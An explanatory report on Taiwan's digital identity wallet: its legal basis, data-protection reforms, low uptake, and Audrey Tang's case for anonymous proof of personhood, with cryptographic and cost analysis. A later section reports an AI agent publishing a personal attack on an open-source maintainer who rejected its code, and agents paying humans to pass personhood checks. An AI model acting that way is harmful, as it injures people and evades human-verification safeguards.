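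Chen said the project was not seeking that status, which would involve long procedures and many audits. Chen and a colleague instead argued that showing a credential should count as an ordinary electronic signature, with which the holder agrees to hand over certain fields for a stated reason. Officials had not confirmed that reading as of May 2025. If it is wrong, a customer and a company that disagree about what the customer consented to will have little basis for settling the dispute.

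The case for a special law is weaker for the wallet than it was for the New eID. Judges and the Control Yuan objected to forcing a chip card on everyone without the legislature's approval, but nobody has to install the wallet. A statute could still do things that software cannot, such as forbidding shops to refuse paper documents or fining a verifier that asks for fields it does not need. The revised plan calls for guidelines for government agencies and a review of rules that accept only paper applications. The legal study was still under way in April 2026, according to MODA's *第23次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a department heads' meeting. That month, when the public had been using the app for four months, the ministry also told the legislature that it would set up a governance framework during the year.

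General data-protection law has changed more since 2021. In a 2022 case about a research database built from national health-insurance records, the Constitutional Court held that the constitutional right to privacy requires an independent body to protect personal data. The New eID's opponents had demanded such a body.

The government opened a preparatory office for a Personal Data Protection Commission in December 2023. Amendments promulgated on 11 November 2025 establish the commission and let it inspect organisations and order them to correct faults. They also require organisations to report data breaches to the commission and to the people affected. In January 2026 the commission put draft implementing rules out for a 60-day consultation. The government decides when the amendments take effect, and it had not set a date when Nationality for All updated its profile on 27 February 2026.

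The wallet's public trial began five weeks after the amendments but before they took effect. In 2020 Tang had wanted an independent agency in place before the New eID went out to the public, a condition Tang's successors did not apply to the wallet.

The wallet resolves the objection to compulsion, at least while physical documents remain valid everywhere. It also lets holders see and refuse each request, which the public zone of the New eID's chip would not have done. It does not require buying 30 million blank cards from foreign suppliers, but holders now depend on the security of iPhones and Android phones.

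The objections about linkability and the missing statute still stand, and the one about supervision will stand until the commission has its powers. The ministry says that storing data on phones greatly reduces the risk of hackers breaking into a central database. This is true only in that the wallet does not add another such database. The household-registration system, where the leaked data came from, still keeps its records, as do the licensing office and the telecom companies.

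### How many people use it

MODA told the legislature that more than 2,200 companies, agencies, groups and individuals had applied for an account in the wallet's sandbox by the end of December 2025. An account shows an interest in testing, and few applicants have gone on to offer a service.

The 17 December pilot had six scenarios: digital access, car rental, proof of graduation and employment, parcel pickup, visitor management and mobile services. MODA's announcement described only parcel pickup as already running. About 4,400 FamilyMart stores accepted the wallet from the start, and 7-Eleven planned to expand acceptance from a few branches to more than 7,200 on 24 December.

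People had downloaded the app 72,100 times by 5 January 2026, according to MODA's *第20次主管會議紀錄* (2026). The ministry's April report to the legislature gave a total of over 90,000, about 0.4% of the population even if every download came from a different person. Downloads slowed sharply, from almost 4,000 a day in the first three weeks to only a few hundred a day after that, assuming the second figure dates from around the end of March.

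The wallet had few other uses in those months. According to MODA's April minutes, a card for checking driving licences went live on 30 March for use in car rental. Degree certificates from National Taiwan University, National Cheng Kung University and the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology followed on 1 April. The last of these limits the service to graduates who received a digital diploma from June 2026. In December the ministry had presented the wallet to a Taipei car-rental association, which welcomed the idea. In January it briefed 15 companies whose interests included ticketing and passwordless login.

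TW FidO, the Interior Ministry's app for the phone version of the Citizen Digital Certificate, is far ahead of the wallet. TVBS News' *TW FidO used 12.61 million times by October* (2025) reported that the app had issued more than 1.17 million certificates by the end of October 2025 and that people had used it 12.61 million times. Nearly 350 agencies and companies accepted it. TW FidO had a head start of more than three years, and it lets people log in to government services and sign documents, which they have to do anyway. Yet it still handles only a small fraction of the certificate's total use. The wallet has to compete with a plastic card that already works at the counter. Chen saw this difficulty early and wanted the project to focus on things people could do only with a digital wallet, such as renting a car with just a phone.

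The comparison also overstates the wallet's use, because it counts downloads, and some people may install the app but never use it. Neither the January minutes nor the April report gives the number of times people have shown a credential. This may be partly because credentials go straight from phone to verifier, so the ministry can't count them, though the store chains could still report their totals.

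The ministry's revised plan aims to connect 5 public or private bodies to the wallet by the end of 2026, 10 by 2027 and 15 by 2028. The three telecom companies and two store chains in the December pilot already add up to five. The plan also aims for an app-store rating of 2 out of 5 in 2026, rising to 3 in 2028. It sets no target for the number of users or how often they show a credential.

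## Tang's case for proving personhood without giving a name

Tang's argument starts from the fact that generative AI lets one operator pose as many people by creating countless lifelike accounts, which Tang says damages public debate. AI has also made fraud easier. On 4 February 2025, in archive.tw's *Interview with Aleenah* (2025), Tang said AI could now run a scam from start to finish with no person directly involved.

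On 27 March 2024 Tang told visiting students that content alone no longer shows whether its author is real, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. Tang added that sign-up checks are easy to cheat, whether they ask for a photo of a passport or a video of the user turning their head. Watching how an account behaves takes too long. In another interview published by the ministry, Tang said a convincing bot might run for hours or even weeks before it did anything bot-like.

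As minister, Tang argued for treating every account as a bot until something shows otherwise: "only digitally signed people are people, everything else is a bot". The government had already done something similar with its text messages. In archive.tw's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024), Tang explains that official texts come from the number 111, so people can dismiss a "power company" message from any other number.

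Tang warned that applying this rule to everyone by making people sign with their names could easily produce a "real-name Internet" with "draconian state surveillance". Tang therefore wanted names from advertisers but not from ordinary users. Taiwan now requires a certified digital signature on adverts on Meta's platforms and YouTube, which Tang traced to an online assembly of 450 citizens. The draft rules left out Wikipedia and Ptt, a large Taiwanese discussion forum, because neither sells wider reach for posts. Tang worried most for whistleblowers and others who speak anonymously, and hoped the wallet would protect them.

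In Tang's example of an online debate about Taipei's city budget, participants would prove they live in the city without revealing a name, address or ID number. Tang says this selective disclosure ensures that one person is behind each account, "making it impossible for a foreign actor to control 5,000 accounts".

Tang calls for two safeguards. The state must not track each use of a signature, and credentials must work across borders so that people can show foreign websites they are human. Working across borders is harder for Taiwan than for most countries because few governments recognise it as a state. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Ethereum Foundation*, a meeting with the non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, Tang proposed working with any issuer that meets the technical standard.

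### Why proof of residence is not enough

The steps up to the budget debate are sound, but the claim about 5,000 accounts does not follow from selective disclosure. Two accounts that each prove "resident of Taipei" may belong to two residents or to one resident who signed up twice. Selective disclosure lets the forum keep out people without a Taipei credential, but it does not show how many residents hold the accounts.

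The wallet's linkability helps the forum somewhat, because the forum receives the phone's public key every time a holder shows a credential and could refuse a second account with the same key. But a holder who loads the credential into a second wallet inside the app gets a new key and new hashes, and looks to the forum like another resident. An issuer could allow only one valid copy per person and cancel the old one when issuing a new one. The forum would then have to keep checking its existing members against the cancellation list. Otherwise, a holder could open an account, replace the credential and open another.

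One-time copies are meant to stop a person's uses of a credential from being linked, but they would make the counting problem worse. One person with a batch of fifty can pass for fifty residents, and a hundred such batches would be enough for 5,000 accounts.

Tang's claim fits the early prototype better than the app the ministry launched. In March 2024, Tang told the students about a working demonstration that linked a Citizen Digital Certificate to an Ethereum account and produced a zero-knowledge proof of personhood without contacting the state. The prototype used Semaphore, a group-membership tool that can stop the same member from signing up twice, but the ministry later left it out.

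### The two requirements of a personhood credential

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, give the fullest statement of the idea. The paper's 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, MIT and other institutions. They describe a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing who, and they set two requirements:

1. **Credential limits.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It also makes holders renew the credential or prove themselves again from time to time, so that lent and stolen credentials stop working.
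2. **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder uses a different pseudonym with each service. Services cannot match these pseudonyms with each other, and the issuer cannot trace them, even if they all pool their records.

The argument relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. An issuer therefore needs some evidence from the physical world, such as a visit to an office or a passport that the holder once collected in person.

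They prefer several issuers, each giving a person one credential. A single issuer would have too much power over who counts as a person, while unlimited credentials would not limit how many accounts someone could have. With a handful of issuers, each person could have a handful of accounts.

Their reason for counting people rather than inspecting content is stronger than Tang's remark that fakes have become convincing. If a thousand fake accounts only reposted articles by real people, a perfect detector of AI-written text would find nothing, but readers would still get a false idea of how many people agreed.

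### How a phone computes a pseudonym

A common way to meet both requirements has four steps:

1. At enrolment, the phone generates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer checks that the person has no credential yet and signs *s* in a disguised form, without seeing it.
2. When the holder joins a service, the phone computes the pseudonym as hash(*s*, name of the service).
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof of two statements: an approved issuer signed *s*, and the pseudonym comes from that *s* and this service's name.
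4. The service looks for the pseudonym among its existing accounts and refuses a duplicate.

Here is how this would work for Wang Mei-ling, who holds the invented driving licence, and for a neighbour. The pseudonyms are invented and shortened.

| Person | Service | Pseudonym | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Mei-ling | City budget forum | 8c1f… | New account |
| Wang Mei-ling, second attempt | City budget forum | 8c1f… | Refused |
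| Wang Mei-ling | Concert ticket site | e07a… | New account |
| Neighbour | City budget forum | 41d9… | New account |

The forum and the ticket site cannot link 8c1f… and e07a… to the same person, because nobody can recover *s* from a hash. The proof in step 3 prevents Wang from inventing a new secret for each account.

The issuer must not know *s*, or it could calculate every holder's pseudonym on every service. For the same reason, the lifelong ID number cannot serve as the secret. Citizens' numbers have only about half a billion possible values, so even an outsider could try them all on an ordinary computer.

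Holders also have to keep the same secret when they change phones. If a new phone generates a new secret, every service will treat its holder as a new person, who can open a second account or return after a ban. Holders could back up the secret, but some would lose the backup. The issuer would then have to either shut them out or give them a second identity, and could limit abuse by allowing, say, one replacement a year.

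The wallet, as Chen described it in 2025, does not provide these pseudonyms. Its keys change when the user changes phones. A separate wallet for each forum would give some of the privacy but would not limit how many accounts a person could open, because the user decides how many wallets to create. Even so, the first of three aims in MODA's wallet plan is a signing mechanism that would "fundamentally" prevent deepfakes and digital fraud.

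### What people have built since

Developers outside the ministry have come closer to what Tang describes. Huang Yen-lin, who left the ministry in spring 2025, started a civic project called *有備而來* (roughly "Come Prepared"), supported by an Ethereum Foundation fellowship. The project is a prototype of an identity document that would still work if the government's systems failed. One of its four intended uses is anonymous voting with one vote per person, based on zero-knowledge proofs.

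Chen (2026), in *Age Assurance Frameworks, and Digital Identity Wallet*, presents a demonstration for the forum Ptt built with OpenAC, an Ethereum Foundation system. Users prove that they own a Citizen Digital Certificate or its phone version, and nobody can link one proof to another. This is promising because millions of people already have the certificate. However, unlinkable proof of ownership is not enough for a personhood credential, because the forum must also be able to refuse a second account from the same owner.

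The European Union has taken on the easier problem of verifying age, which does not require checking whether one person has opened several accounts. On 15 April 2026 the European Commission announced an age-verification app and described it as completely anonymous. W3C's *Digital Wallets Age Verification* quotes the Commission's statement and cautions that much work remains on this kind of privacy.

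Private companies have issued credentials on a much larger scale. World, the best known, scans people's irises and checks that it has not seen them before. DiResta, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes another company, Humanity Protocol, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. It had issued about nine million "Human IDs", but in audio leaked in 2025 its founder admitted that it had verified only about one million of them as human.

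### What 5,000 accounts would cost

People can rent out even a well-designed personhood credential. In an example with invented prices, an attacker pays $0.50 for each account's phone number and set-up, $5 to find each person willing to lend a credential, and $20 for each session in which that person proves their personhood.

| Forum's rule | Lenders needed | Cost of 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
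| No credential | 0 | $2,500 |
| Proof of residence, no limit per person | 1 | $2,525, plus the work of reloading the credential |
| Three accounts per person | 1,667 | $44,175 |
| One account per person | 5,000 | $127,500 |
| One account per person, with a new proof every month for a year | 5,000 | $1,227,500 |

At these prices, requiring proof of residence alone raises an attacker's costs by 1%, while limiting each person to one account multiplies them by about fifty. The higher cost would make spamming unprofitable for someone who earns $5 from each account, but a foreign government that wanted to influence a city's politics could easily afford it.

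Exposure might be a bigger problem for the attacker than money. An attack on this scale would need about one in 500 of Taipei's residents to lend their credentials, and any of them could go to the police. If each lender had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that all 5,000 would keep quiet would be below 1%. The forum can also ban the pseudonym of any account it catches, which forces the attacker to find another lender. The added risk and expense are good reasons to want the limit, but they don't make the attack impossible.

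Tang's second safeguard could give the attacker an easier method. If a forum accepts foreign credentials, a hostile government can issue 5,000 of them to people who do not exist. The budget debate avoids this because only Taipei residents may join, but an international forum would have to decide which governments to trust.

People with more than one nationality or residency pose a smaller problem. Tang, who is also an e-resident of Lithuania, told the Ethereum Foundation that Tang's Lithuanian and Taiwanese identities should count as one vote. With the method above they would count as two, because each credential contains its own secret. To count them once, the two issuers would have to compare records, or Tang would have to use the same secret with both.

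### Lent credentials and AI agents

Adler and colleagues expected a market in rented credentials. They warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and hand the account to a bot, much as people are already paid a fraction of a cent to solve visual puzzles for bots. Since then, according to DiResta, AI agents have begun hiring people for errands through a site called RentAHuman. An agent that cannot visit an issuer's office could pay someone who can. Frequent renewal and a limit on accounts per credential would make such deals less valuable but cause honest users more trouble.

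Theft is harder to price because the victim doesn't agree to anything. In June 2025, several Taiwanese banks stopped accepting the Citizen Digital Certificate for opening accounts online after a series of impersonation frauds, according to Huang's project document. The mathematics of the signature doesn't prevent impersonation if a criminal can obtain or use a certificate in someone else's name. A thief might also take the victim's only place on a forum.

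A person can also open an account honestly and then let an AI agent run it. The credential shows that a person signed up, not who wrote a particular post. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that one automated account does much less harm than thousands. They also suggest that agents carry proof that a real person authorised them.

DiResta gives an example of why this might help. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a volunteer-run charting program. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. Whoever had launched the agent was hard to identify. If matplotlib had required proof of delegation, it could have banned the person behind Rathbun without learning their name.

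Tang now puts more weight on proving personhood than on spotting deepfakes. In a conversation on 13 July 2026 published by archive.tw (2026), Tang said that identity is also about "proving who answers for you". Tang has publicly linked a personal Ethereum name to an AI agent's, using a non-transferable token. This suits a well-known official, but it would expose anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. People can be banned under a pseudonym that hides who they are, but suing them requires a name. Tang has not explained how an agent's anonymous owner could be held answerable in a lawsuit. A court may need the power to order someone to reveal the owner.

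### Exclusion and the power of issuers

A credential based on government records excludes people who have none, such as stateless people. Biometric systems can also exclude people. DiResta cites India's Aadhaar, where failed checks have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. Some systems instead let existing members vouch for newcomers, which requires no documents but disadvantages people with few connections. Accepting several kinds of issuer is the usual response to these problems, and a good one, but each additional issuer also lets most people get another account.

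Unlinkable pseudonyms prevent an issuer from tracking people, but it can still refuse them credentials or cancel the ones they have. It could also secretly issue credentials to people who don't exist. Since nobody can trace a pseudonym to its holder, outsiders would struggle to detect 5,000 invented residents in a city of more than two million. An issuer could publish how many credentials it has issued, but an excess of 0.2% would not stand out. Tang wants communities to govern this layer and opposes making any single provider, including World, the only way to prove personhood. That would limit the harm from one dishonest issuer if services could stop accepting its credentials.

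The public seems to want different issuers for different purposes. For *Verifying Humanness*, Ide and Sharma held interviews and design sessions with 27 people, who trusted governments most overall but did not want them involved in social media. One participant objected to "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram". The study is small, but a survey that DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, is consistent with it. More than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, and only about 25% for social media.

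### Checks everywhere and anonymous speech

Services might start asking for proof of personhood when they don't need it. DiResta compares this to the history of the US Social Security number. The government introduced the number in 1936 to keep Social Security records, and later cards said they were not for identification. But the tax authority adopted the number in 1962, and banks had to collect it from 1970. DiResta wants much of the internet to stay open to people who don't prove anything.

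Tang's rule that everything unsigned is a bot could make the wallet less voluntary. Nobody has to install it, but if forums hide or ignore unsigned posts, people who want an audience will have little choice. Critics of the New eID objected to compulsion by law, and here the same pressure could build up without a law. Tang's narrower policy of requiring signatures only for adverts avoids this problem and is easier to defend than the broader rule.

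Even with perfect cryptography, having one pseudonym per service would make anonymous speech riskier, because it links everything a person writes there. A single careless detail could reveal who wrote years of posts. On an ordinary forum, a whistleblower can open a new account for one disclosure and then abandon it. A service can restore some of this protection by allowing three accounts per person, or by adding the year to the hash so that everyone gets a new pseudonym each January. Both changes also help attackers and people trying to evade a ban.

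Chen doubts that discussion forums need identity checks. At the May 2025 W3C meeting, Will Abramson suggested using the wallet in Taiwan's online public consultations, where people may want to stay anonymous but organisers want to know who is eligible. Chen, who had worked with Ptt, replied that there is little reason to establish who said what on a forum unless something important depends on it. Chen's later Ptt demonstration addresses the privacy part of this concern, since it would not reveal users' identities to the forum, but it does not show that Ptt needs the check. The case for checking is stronger in a budget vote, because the result depends on how many people are on each side, whereas forum readers can judge an argument without knowing how many people agree with it.
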